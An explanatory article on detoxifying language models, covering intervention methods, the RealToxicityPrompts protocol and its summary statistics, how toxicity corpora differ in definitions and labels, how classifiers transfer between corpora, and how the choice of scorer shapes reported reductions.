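# Do detoxification methods generalise across toxicity corpora?

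## What does it mean to detoxify a language model, and how is success scored?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and appending it. Developers train these models on huge quantities of web text, some of it rude, abusive or hateful, and the models can reproduce such language even after a harmless prompt. Researchers call this language toxic, although the exact definition varies between labelled datasets. They use "detoxification" for almost any method of reducing it.

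The word covers three tasks, and success at one of them is only weak evidence about the others. One involves no generated text at all. Inside a model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations (4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and a single vector can also stand for a whole sentence. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, tried to take the toxicity out of sentence vectors from BERT, an older model that encodes text. They masked the words in a toxic comment that contributed most to a classifier's toxicity score, and subtracted the vector of the masked sentence from the vector of the original. From many such differences they extracted a toxic subspace, a small set of directions along which toxic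 and non-toxic versions differ. They then removed from each sentence vector $w$ its component in that subspace $V$:

$$\hat{w} = w - \langle w, V\rangle V$$

In two dimensions, with a sentence at (3, 4) and a toxic direction of (1, 0), this projection leaves (0, 4).

Researchers usually check such a removal with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations while the language model stays frozen. If the probe separates toxic from non-toxic sentences before the projection and does no better than chance afterwards, a weighted sum no longer recovers the label. Wang and colleagues relied on the same principle and looked for a drop in toxicity classification accuracy. They deliberately left out generation because they could not have separated the effect of the projection from that of the decoding step. Their test therefore does not measure what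 a model would write, since a probe may pick up information that plays no part in generation or miss information that does.

The more familiar task is to make a model's own continuations less toxic. The remaining one is rewriting: a system receives a toxic sentence and returns a civil sentence with the same content. Its scoring needs more parts, since a system that answered every insult with a remark about the weather would be perfectly non-toxic. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) lists the customary criteria as style accuracy (does a classifier accept the output as non-toxic?), similarity of content, and fluency. The 2025 edition of the TextDetox shared task, a public competition in rewriting, multiplied them. As *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives the formula, each rewrite earns

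$$J = \text{fluency} \times (0.4\,\text{sim}_{\text{input}} + 0.6\,\text{sim}_{\text{reference}}) \times \text{style accuracy}$$

where the two similarities compare the output with the toxic original and with a human rewrite. Because the score is a product, a near-zero on any factor sinks the whole. No automatic scheme of this kind yet has general acceptance and a strong correlation with human judgement, according to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*.

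### Where the methods intervene

For generated text, the methods differ mainly in which part of the model they touch.

Further training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training, by continuing that training on chosen text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores. A later variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and raises the probability of the non-toxic text in each pair.

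Reweighting leaves the weights alone and alters the next-token probabilities during generation. DExperts, in the version that Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used as a baseline, needs a second model fine-tuned on toxic text and gives each candidate token the score

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{base}} - \beta \log p_{\text{toxic}}$$

Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, while the toxic model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the odds between them change from 1:1 to 12:1 in favour of the token to which the toxic model gave the lower probability.

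Steering changes a model's activations. Researchers compute a vector $v$ in advance, typically by contrasting toxic with non-toxic examples, and add a multiple of it at a chosen layer while the model generates text: $X \leftarrow X + \alpha v$. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) separates this from parameter editing, which modifies the weights directly. Task arithmetic, a form of parameter editing, fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. ProFS, which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, instead projects a toxic subspace out of certain weight matrices: $W \leftarrow (I - P_{\text{toxic}})W$. This is the operation performed on (3, 4) above, applied to weights.

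These families overlap. Uppaal and colleagues argue that their edit approximates a single, less noisy step of DPO, and Lu and colleagues show that fine-tuning on their specially generated text has roughly the same effect as task arithmetic. Nearly all of the methods need a contrast between toxic and non-toxic text, which they usually get from a body of examples called the source corpus.

### The chain behind a reported number

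Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS cut the toxicity of GPT-2 medium from 48 to about 27 per cent. The source corpus consisted of 500 pairs, each a Wikipedia passage and a toxic counterpart that another language model had generated. The test prompts came from a deliberately difficult subset of RealToxicityPrompts. The scorer, which assigned each output a toxicity value, was Detoxify, an open-source classifier. A different source corpus, set of prompts or scorer would probably change the percentages.

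Detoxifying a model and scoring the result involves seven elements, in this order: source corpus, method, test prompts, sampled continuations, scorer, threshold and summary statistic. The table below gives three examples. One is the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which makes small changes to the numerical form of the prompt until the continuation scores as non-toxic.

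| | Gehman and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Saglam and Kalogerias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source corpus | About 150,000 web documents with the lowest Perspective scores | 25,150 examples of hate speech from the DGHS dataset | None; the method queries the scorer |
| Method | Further training of GPT-2 | Fine-tuning on text that a toxic model finds unlikely | Small shifts in the prompt's embeddings |
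| Test prompts | RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 | ToxiGen, 940 (implicit toxicity) | RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 "challenging" prompts, and two other sets |
| Continuations per prompt | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Scorer | Perspective API | Detoxify | Perspective API |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main statistics | Expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability | The same two | Maximum, mean, "toxicity rate" |

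Perspective API is a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It has been the de facto standard in this field and will close at the end of 2026 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*).

In the first column of the table, the same classifier, Perspective, appears at three links. Its scores determined which documents GPT-2 trained on, which prompts counted as toxic, and how toxic the output was rated. The source corpus, test prompts and scorer therefore agree partly because they share a labelling scheme, which is a case of shared label origin. The measured improvement may be real, but it is a reduction in toxicity as Perspective scores it.

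### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Much later work copies the procedure of Gehman and colleagues. They started from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit, split it into sentences and used Perspective to score each sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. Random sampling would have produced very few toxic sentences, since only 2.1 per cent of the documents in the collection scored 0.5 or more. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Prompts that themselves scored above 0.5 counted as toxic, which gave roughly 22,000 toxic and 77,000 non-toxic prompts.

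For each prompt, the model under test generates 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one. The model samples at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and uses nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. Each prompt needs several continuations because sampling is random, and the same prompt can produce twenty harmless continuations before a toxic one.

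### Four ways to summarise the scores

The score of continuation $j$ to prompt $i$ is $s_{ij}$. There are $N$ prompts with $k$ continuations each, and the threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.5. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Mean toxicity} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{Toxicity rate} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[s_{ij}\ge\tau]$$

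$$\text{Expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{Toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\max_{j} s_{ij}\ge\tau\big]$$

An invented example with two prompts and four continuations shows how far apart they can lie.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
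| Prompt B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The eight scores add up to 2.80, so mean toxicity is 0.35. One of the eight continuations reaches 0.5, so the toxicity rate is 0.125. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.85 and 0.45, which is 0.65. One of the two prompts produces at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.5. Prompt B has the higher mean, but none of its continuations reaches 0.5, so it doesn't raise the toxicity rate or the toxicity probability. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise the toxicity rate to 0.5 and the toxicity probability to 1, even though the text is unchanged.

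Gehman and colleagues' two statistics also depend on $k$. If a model crosses the threshold in 3 of every 100 continuations, independently each time, the chance of at least one crossing in 25 continuations is $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or about 53 per cent. With 3 continuations it is about 9 per cent. So their toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts does not mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered that probability to 0.23, and the expected maximum from 0.51 to 0.37. PPLM, a method that adjusts activations during generation with the help of a toxicity classifier, did better, at 0.17 and 0.32. But PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, and some of its lead may come from the smaller sample, since a maximum over 10 continuations tends to be lower than a maximum over 25.

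The same statistic can also go by different names. Saglam and Kalogerias use "toxicity rate" for the toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Their results for GPT-2 Large also show that the choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. DeStein, a steering method, had a lower average maximum toxicity than their own method (0.116 against 0.156), but 6.2 per cent of its prompts led to a continuation over the threshold, against 0.3 per cent for theirs. This is probably because their procedure stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, so it almost always gets under the threshold but doesn't lower the score further.

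### Perplexity, or what the model lost

A model that produced only gibberish would do well on all four statistics. Hence the companion figure in most of these studies, perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

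Researchers use perplexity in two ways, and the resulting numbers are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues ran the detoxified model over ordinary web text to check whether it still predicted normal language, and found that further training raised its perplexity only slightly, from 18.04 to 18.57. Lu and colleagues used a different model, LLaMA2-7B, to compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output, which checks whether that output reads like normal language.

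An ablation by Uppaal and colleagues shows why a toxicity score should be read alongside perplexity. Their method removes toxic directions but preserves the average direction of non-toxic sentences, which seems to carry stop words and other frequent tokens. When they skipped this step, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for the full method, but perplexity rose to 94.9, from 29.7 in the unedited model, and the continuations were nonsense. Steering has the same problem. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steered GPT-2 along features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many components. Weak steering left fluency intact, but at strengths from 1.5 to 2.5 almost none of the sampled continuations were fluent.

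A model's perplexity on one kind of text doesn't guarantee similar perplexity on another. Uppaal and colleagues measured it on the same Wikipedia collection that supplied their non-toxic examples, so they could have missed damage to the model's handling of informal speech, for example.

The same worry applies to every step once the text changes. Lu and colleagues' experiment included a small change of this kind. The source corpus covered hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, while the test prompts also included physical and mental disability. If toxicity had fallen less on the disability prompts, the model might still have been producing that kind of abuse, or Detoxify might have scored such text differently from the start. Testing on other text therefore raises two questions, whether a method built from one corpus still works and whether the measurement still means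 the same thing.

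## What do different toxicity corpora call toxic, and do classifiers carry over between them?

A detoxification method that learns from a toxicity corpus inherits both its texts and its labels. Agreement between two corpora is easiest to study without detoxification, by training a classifier on one and counting how often its predictions match the labels of the other. For most of the field's history the match has been poor, partly because the builders of these corpora were looking for different things. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications on toxic content and found no common definition of it.

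Detoxification researchers mainly use the seven corpora in the table below. Two come from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective. The Wikipedia corpus contains comments from the encyclopedia's discussion pages. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) reports that ten crowd workers read each comment and the majority decided its label. Civil Comments comes from the comment sections of news sites. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) mistakenly gives Civil Comments as the origin of a set of about 160,000 comments that *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) lists under Wikipedia.

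ToxiGen and Dynamically Generated Hate Speech (DGHS) contain no text from real discussions. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generated the ToxiGen statements from prompts containing a few examples, and most labels record only whether those examples were toxic or harmless. For DGHS, people wrote sentences to fool a hate-speech classifier, which developers retrained on those sentences before the next round.

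| Corpus | What counts as positive | Origin of the text | Origin of the label | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Jigsaw) | Rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that could drive someone out of the conversation | Wikipedia discussion pages | Majority of ten crowd workers | 9.6% |
| Civil Comments | Nearly the same wording | News sites | Share of crowd workers who chose "toxic" | About 8% at a threshold of 0.5 |
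| RealToxicityPrompts | A Perspective score of at least 0.5 | Web pages linked from Reddit | Perspective | Half of the sentences, 22% of the prompts |
| ToxiGen | Harmful statements about a minority group, mostly without slurs | GPT-3 | The examples GPT-3 read; people checked a sample | About half |
| Implicit Hate | Open or coded disparagement of a protected group | Twitter, mainly US extremist accounts | Crowd workers, with experts for the subtypes | Somewhat over a third |
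| DGHS | Hostility towards a group, unless the group is historically dominant | Sentences written to fool a classifier | Annotators on the project | 54% |
| ParaDetox | Vulgar or profane language, whether or not it is hateful | Twitter, Reddit and comment sections | Crowd workers, who also wrote a civil version | Every original sentence |

The last column reflects how the builders collected their texts, not how common abuse is. Between 0.1 and 3 per cent of randomly sampled tweets are abusive, according to an estimate cited by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, so builders look for ways to raise the share of abusive texts. The Wikipedia project, for instance, added comments by blocked users.

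The corpora define toxicity differently. The two Jigsaw corpora define it by how a comment would affect a conversation. DGHS, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate require a group as the target, while ParaDetox goes by the wording. Swearing at a broken printer would therefore count as toxic in ParaDetox but not as hate speech in DGHS. A politely worded claim that some ethnic group is less intelligent would be hate speech under the DGHS definition, but it contains no profanity and so would not count as toxic in ParaDetox. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), like Lu and colleagues, uses DGHS as its source corpus and ToxiGen as its test corpus. Since both are about groups, success there is weak evidence that a method works on profanity or personal insults.

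### One corpus, several shares of hate

Researchers usually have to reduce each corpus's labels to two before comparing corpora, and this can change the share of positive examples more than switching corpora would. The Davidson corpus, a widely used set of 24,802 tweets, has three classes. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) reports that 5.8 per cent of the tweets are hate speech, 77.4 per cent are offensive language and 16.8 per cent are neither. If only hate speech counts as positive, 5.8 per cent of the corpus is positive, but including offensive language raises this to 83.2 per cent. In HateXplain, a corpus of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, the same change raises the share from 29.5 to 56.7 per cent.

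There is no agreed way to reconcile labels across corpora. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges the hateful and offensive classes of HateXplain, and notes that readers should bear this simplification in mind when comparing datasets. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, drop texts with ambiguous labels such as "abusive" because these texts may not be hateful. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) pools toxicity and hate-speech corpora, saying that most of them use the terms almost interchangeably and that the findings should differ little. Pooling may be safe for that paper's question, whether machine translation helps with classification in other languages, but the cross-dataset results below suggest it is a poor general rule.

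### Different texts or different labels

Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its label, with $y = 1$ for toxic or hateful. A corpus is then a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The factor $P(x)$ describes how often each text appears in the corpus. Wikipedia comments discuss deleted articles and image copyright much more often than tweets do. The factor $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a given text receives a given label. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko use "selection bias" for a mismatch in topics or class sizes, and "task formulation bias" for a mismatch in class definitions and annotation. Their division is much the same as this one, except that selection bias covers slightly more than a difference in $P(x)$, because the proportion of toxic texts depends on both factors.

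Khurana and colleagues compared the written definitions of hate speech in HateXplain and DGHS and found that HateXplain explicitly includes men and white people among the possible targets, whereas DGHS explicitly excludes them. An annotator who reads "Men are useless" as an attack on men can label it hateful under the HateXplain definition, but must label it "not hate" under the DGHS definition, however hostile it seems. $P(y \mid x)$ therefore differs between the two definitions even though the text is the same.

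More data helps with the first kind of difference, but only if it covers what the training corpus lacks. Suppose corpora A and B would label every sentence alike, but A has no sentences about disability. A classifier trained on A has no examples from which to learn how to label them. Adding a few thousand labelled sentences on disability to A fixes this, because B would label them the same way. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko instead added more Wikipedia comments to a balanced training set of Wikipedia comments, tripling it from 10,000 to 30,000, average accuracy on tweets did not change.

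With the second kind, as the data from A grows, a good classifier approaches $P_A(y = 1 \mid x)$, which describes how texts are labelled in corpus A. If 5 per cent of the texts in B are insults against men, which are labelled hateful in A but not in B, a classifier that has learned A's labels perfectly will get all of them wrong, and more examples from A will not reduce that 5 per cent error.

Pooling the corpora doesn't remove the conflict either. If a sentence appears nine times with A's label of hate and once with B's label of not hate, the best estimate from the pool is a 0.9 probability of hate, which still favours A's label. Adding more of B would move the estimate towards B's label and make it less accurate for A. Giving the classifier the applicable definition $d$ as a further input resolves the conflict, because it then estimates $P(y \mid x, d)$. Older classifiers have no place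 for this input, but a language model can, at least in principle, take it in the prompt.

The same text seldom appears in two corpora, so it is hard to measure how much of a real mismatch is of each kind. Edman and colleagues combined 36 English datasets into a training set of about 650,000 examples. After temporarily reducing the labels to two classes, they found only 75 examples that appeared in more than one dataset with conflicting labels, and they kept the "hateful or offensive" label for these. The low count doesn't show that the datasets agree almost perfectly, because it covers only texts that recur, and two definitions can conflict over thousands of sentences without having been applied to the same one.

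### The annotators behind the label

Two corpora with word-for-word the same definition could still differ in $P(y \mid x)$, since somebody has to apply the definition. If $a$ stands for a type of annotator and $P(a)$ for the share of that type among those who label the corpus, then

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(y = 1 \mid x, a)$$

A majority-vote label can depend on the mix of annotators. Suppose 80 per cent of one group would call a post toxic, but only 30 per cent of another would. If the groups are the same size, 55 per cent of all annotators would call it toxic, and the majority label will usually be "toxic". If the second group is three times as large, the figure falls to 42.5 per cent and the label will probably be "not toxic". Majority labels also omit how close the vote was. In the Wikipedia corpus, a comment that six of ten workers found toxic gets the same label as one that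 all ten found toxic.

There is good evidence that such groups exist. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) asked people of varied backgrounds and political views to rate posts for toxicity, and also measured their beliefs about race, free speech and the harm of hate speech. The more conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The groups therefore rank the posts differently, and no adjustment of the cut-off would reconcile them. The studies show an association between beliefs and ratings, which is enough here because the ratings become the corpus's labels whatever caused them.

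Corpora also differ in whether trained annotators labelled them. Among the datasets in Yin and Zubiaga's review, crowd workers labelled the Davidson, Founta and Wikipedia corpora, while experts labelled the Waseem corpus of racist and sexist tweets. In *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) list the annotator's social bias, familiarity with the topic and sense of context among the reasons labels deviate. They note that labels deviate more when annotators must also name the category of hate and the group it targets.

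Labels can also be inconsistent within one corpus. Khurana and colleagues searched the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large collection of social media posts, for sentences about men. One sentence that called men trash and disgusting was labelled "hate", but two others that called men trash were not. In the Waseem corpus, they found that a statement that a woman must be obedient was labelled "racism". A classifier cannot reliably learn a rule from labels like these, however the corpus defines them.

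### A Wikipedia classifier among tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran the clearest single test. They fine-tuned BERT, the text-encoding model from the previous section, on the Wikipedia corpus and applied the resulting classifier to two Twitter corpora. The Founta corpus has one class for abusive tweets, defined broadly as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language, and another for hateful tweets, which attack people as members of a group. They took racist and sexist tweets from the Waseem corpus. The table gives the share of each class that the classifier got right, first when trained on all the comments and then when trained without the harmless comments on Wikipedia-specific topics such as editing and deletion.

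| Class of tweets | Number | All Wikipedia comments | Without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 27,150 | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem, racist | 1,976 | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem, sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, normal | 53,851 | 96% | 97% |

Moving from Wikipedia to Twitter barely reduced the classifier's performance when the definitions were similar. The Wikipedia definition of toxic and Founta's definition of abusive both cover general rudeness, and the classifier labelled 94 per cent of the abusive tweets correctly. But it missed about two thirds of the racist tweets and three quarters of the sexist ones. The overall macro-averaged F1 was still high, at 0.90, because abusive tweets make up 72 per cent of the toxic class in the test set. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic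 texts that are flagged, and the macro average gives the toxic and normal classes equal weight.)

To examine how much of the failure comes from the texts rather than the labels, the two researchers ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by shared vocabulary, and obtained 20 topics. Eleven of these, with 54 per cent of the comments, dealt with Wikipedia business. When the classifier learned from these topics alone, it labelled a large share of normal tweets toxic, apparently because they did not resemble talk about editing. Removing the harmless comments on these topics improved every row of the table, even though it made the training set smaller. Changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and the F1 score barely changed (0.896 with equal classes, 0.899 with one toxic comment to ten normal ones).

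Correcting for topic added five points on racism and four on sexism, which leaves most of the gap. Some of the remainder probably still comes from differences between the texts, since the Wikipedia corpus contains little abuse directed at particular groups. Differing definitions could also contribute, since the Waseem definition includes tweets that misrepresent a minority or defend xenophobia, and people can do either without being rude. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It does show that profane abuse carries over easily between corpora. One of the 20 topics consisted almost entirely of profanity, and the classifier recognised every racist and sexist tweet in it. Definitions of toxicity differ mainly over implicit toxicity, since nearly all of them include the explicit kind.

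The same researchers also point out that the two errors harm different people, since a false alarm silences someone and a miss leaves abuse in place. They therefore advise reporting accuracy separately for each class.

### How general the failure was

Yin and Zubiaga's review describes several teams that took neural networks with strong scores on one hate-speech corpus and tested them on another. Macro-averaged F1 dropped by around 30 points or more. With fine-tuned BERT, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points across four Twitter corpora. *HateBench* (2025) also reports a marked decline for the original version of the toxicity scorer Detoxify, which was trained only on the Wikipedia comments.

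Part of that drop occurred because two of the older systems had inflated scores on their home corpus, not because they failed to generalise. One system's developers had extracted features from the training and test data together. The other's had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same example could appear in both the training and test sets.

Classifiers do carry over between some corpora. In one set of experiments in the review, classifiers trained on the Jigsaw Wikipedia comments, the Founta tweets or a small corpus of abusive messages scored above 70 on one another's test sets, while any combination with an outside corpus gave about 60 or less. The experimenters attributed the higher scores to the three corpora's high proportion of explicit abuse and less selective data collection, which fits the results on profanity above.

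The studies in the review disagree about what makes a corpus a good source. One team found that a larger proportion of abusive posts helps, another got its best results from the two corpora with the smallest proportion, and a third attributed the success of its own corpus to careful annotation and size. These studies used different classifiers and corpora, and the corpora differ in many ways at once, so a few comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Jin and colleagues summarise a much larger experiment, with 1,698 classifiers, which suggests that a classifier must do well on its own corpus to generalise, that transformer models such as BERT have more potential to generalise than older types, and that inconsistent class definitions make generalisation worse.

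### Do similar definitions help?

Shahi and Majchrzak recommend choosing additional datasets with similar definitions and content, citing earlier work in which adding such datasets improved a classifier. However, Khurana and colleagues looked for this effect directly and did not find it.

DefVerify tests whether a model follows the definition of the dataset it was trained on. It first breaks the definitions of six datasets into components, which cover who can be a target, whether dominant groups count, and whether stereotypes, slurs, group insults or calls for violence count. Many definitions don't mention several of these components. HateXplain's definition, for example, specifies only the target groups. For each component that a definition does mention, DefVerify then checks the trained models against HateCheck, a diagnostic set of short and deliberately obvious sentences. It relabels HateCheck's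 2,968 sentences to fit each definition and adds cases about men and white people, along with general insults and profanity.

The material was easy enough that the researchers expected accuracy of at least about 80 per cent. Most models scored lower than that on components named in their own dataset's definition. The models trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed many attacks on the groups in its definition, and those trained on HateXplain missed hate of nearly every type. The models trained on DGHS were by far the best, but even they labelled hostile sentences about white people as hate speech, contrary to the DGHS definition. A keyword search of the DGHS training data suggested why. Of the sentences that contain the word "white", 746 are labelled "hate" and 394 are not, and many of the hateful ones proclaim white superiority. A model could easily have learned to link the word with the label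 without learning who the target was.

Khurana and colleagues then tested each model on the hate speech in the other five datasets. Models trained on DGHS found about 90 per cent of it in Davidson and 95 per cent in HateXplain, while models trained on the other datasets did notably worse. Models did no better between datasets with similar definitions than between those with dissimilar ones. These figures measure only how much hate speech a model finds, not how much harmless text it flags. More than half of DGHS is hate speech, so models trained on it may label text as hateful more readily. When Khurana and colleagues made the class distribution of DGHS less balanced, its advantage on other datasets shrank significantly.

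Definitions are still relevant despite this finding, but a classifier learns from the labels, which don't reliably follow the written definition. Anyone choosing a source corpus can start by reading its definition, but a few dozen test sentences would probably be more informative.

### Language models, with and without criteria

These experiments used encoders such as BERT or older, simpler classifiers. Larger language models are trained on far more varied text, and two studies from 2026 show how much of the transfer problem remains.

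*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of both types on one corpus and tested them on four others. It reports AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In each cell below, the first number is the AUC on the corpus the model was fine-tuned on, and the second is the average on the other four.

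| Training corpus | BERT | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Mistral Small, 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869, 0.742 | 0.913, 0.889 | 0.912, 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.866, 0.688 | 0.915, 0.864 | 0.924, 0.658 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | 0.845, 0.665 | 0.950, 0.862 | 0.934, 0.809 |

BERT still behaves as it did in the older studies. After training on HateXplain, it loses about half of its margin over chance when tested on other corpora, while Gemma loses about an eighth. Most of the larger models in the study resemble Gemma, but Mistral's performance collapses after training on HateXplain. These AUC results are not comparable with the F1 drops in Yin and Zubiaga's review. AUC ignores the classification threshold, so a model that ranks texts correctly but flags far too many of them can still get a high score.

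Girón and colleagues also asked the models, without training them, for a yes-or-no verdict, using a prompt that gave no criteria. Gemma's AUC was only 0.605 on HateXplain and 0.679 on Measuring Hate Speech. They then replaced the single question with ten narrower ones derived from the hate-speech definitions of international organisations and social media platforms, such as whether the text targets a protected group, whether it dehumanises, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or merely quotes it. Each question came with a short explanation and a few examples, and a decision tree, a set of branching rules, turned the ten answers into a label. With trees trained on other corpora, Gemma's AUC rose to 0.802 on HateXplain and 0.779 on Measuring Hate Speech.

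So explicit criteria appear to help, although the examples and the tree must account for some of the gain. The design is a practical version of $P(y \mid x, d)$. The language model identifies what a text contains, and the tree, which takes almost no time to retrain, applies a particular corpus's labelling policy. But the criteria were general, not the definitions of the corpora under test. The checklist also did not always do better, since Gemma fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech averaged 0.889 on the other corpora, against 0.870 for Gemma with the checklist and a tree trained on the same corpus.

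Edman and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a model, HIPPO, on the combined 36 datasets by fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of these datasets, then repeated the training nine times, leaving out a different one of the nine each time. Comparing these models with HIPPO shows how much of the gain on a dataset comes from the other datasets' labels and how much requires its own.

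| Task | No training | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval: is the tweet offensive? | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Jigsaw: which types of toxicity? | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.7 |
| HateXplain: hateful, offensive or normal? | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| HatEval: second task, two questions about hateful tweets | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| ParaDetox: rewrite the sentence | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 |
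| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Most scores are F1 out of 100, but ParaDetox uses a combined measure of civility, content and fluency. On average, training on the other datasets raises the score by 6 points, and training on the complete collection raises it by 20. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore depends on having seen the test corpus's own training data. This must be due to something particular to each corpus rather than a shortage of examples, since hundreds of thousands remained in every run. Labelling conventions are an obvious candidate, as are topic and task format.

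On 6 of the 17 tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than with no training. Three of these tasks are to decide whether an abusive text is aimed at a target, and Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets' guidelines or collection methods differ. About 51 per cent of the texts in the HatEval training data count as targeted, against 85 and 88 per cent in the other two datasets with such a task. A model that has learned to predict a target nearly every time will mislabel texts in HatEval, even if it interprets the sentences correctly.

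The prompts in this study named a category, such as "hateful", without defining it, because many datasets' definitions or guidelines are not available. GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, averaged 55.3 with no training on these datasets, about the same as the Qwen model that had trained on the others. A stronger model would presumably do better on sentences that are hard to understand, but without a definition it would still have to guess whether insults against men count.

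The ParaDetox row is the most direct evidence about detoxification. Training on the other corpora slightly lowered the model's ParaDetox score for rewriting toxic sentences, from 48.0 to 46.4. Only training on ParaDetox's own sentence pairs improved it by a large amount.

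## How much does the result depend on the classifier that scores it?

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are explicitly toxic, with slurs or profanity, and another 100 are implicitly toxic, without such words. A detoxification method cuts the explicit cases to 20 and leaves the implicit ones unchanged. Toxic outputs fall from 200 to 120, a reduction of 40 per cent. The published figure could be quite different, because it depends on which outputs the classifier labels as toxic.

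Suppose an intervention reduces explicitly toxic outputs from 100 to 20 but leaves 100 implicitly toxic outputs unchanged. A profanity-focused scorer that flags 90 per cent of the explicit cases and 20 per cent of the implicit ones would flag 110 outputs before the intervention and 38 afterwards, an apparent reduction of 65 per cent. A more balanced scorer that flags 60 per cent of the explicit cases and 70 per cent of the implicit ones would flag 130 before and 82 afterwards, an apparent reduction of 37 per cent.

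The measured reduction in toxicity is overstated when the classifier is better at recognising the kind of toxicity that the method removes than the kind it leaves behind. Low accuracy alone doesn't cause this error. If a method cut toxic outputs from 200 to 120, a classifier that missed half of them, whatever their kind, would flag 100 and then 60, which still gives the correct reduction of 40%.

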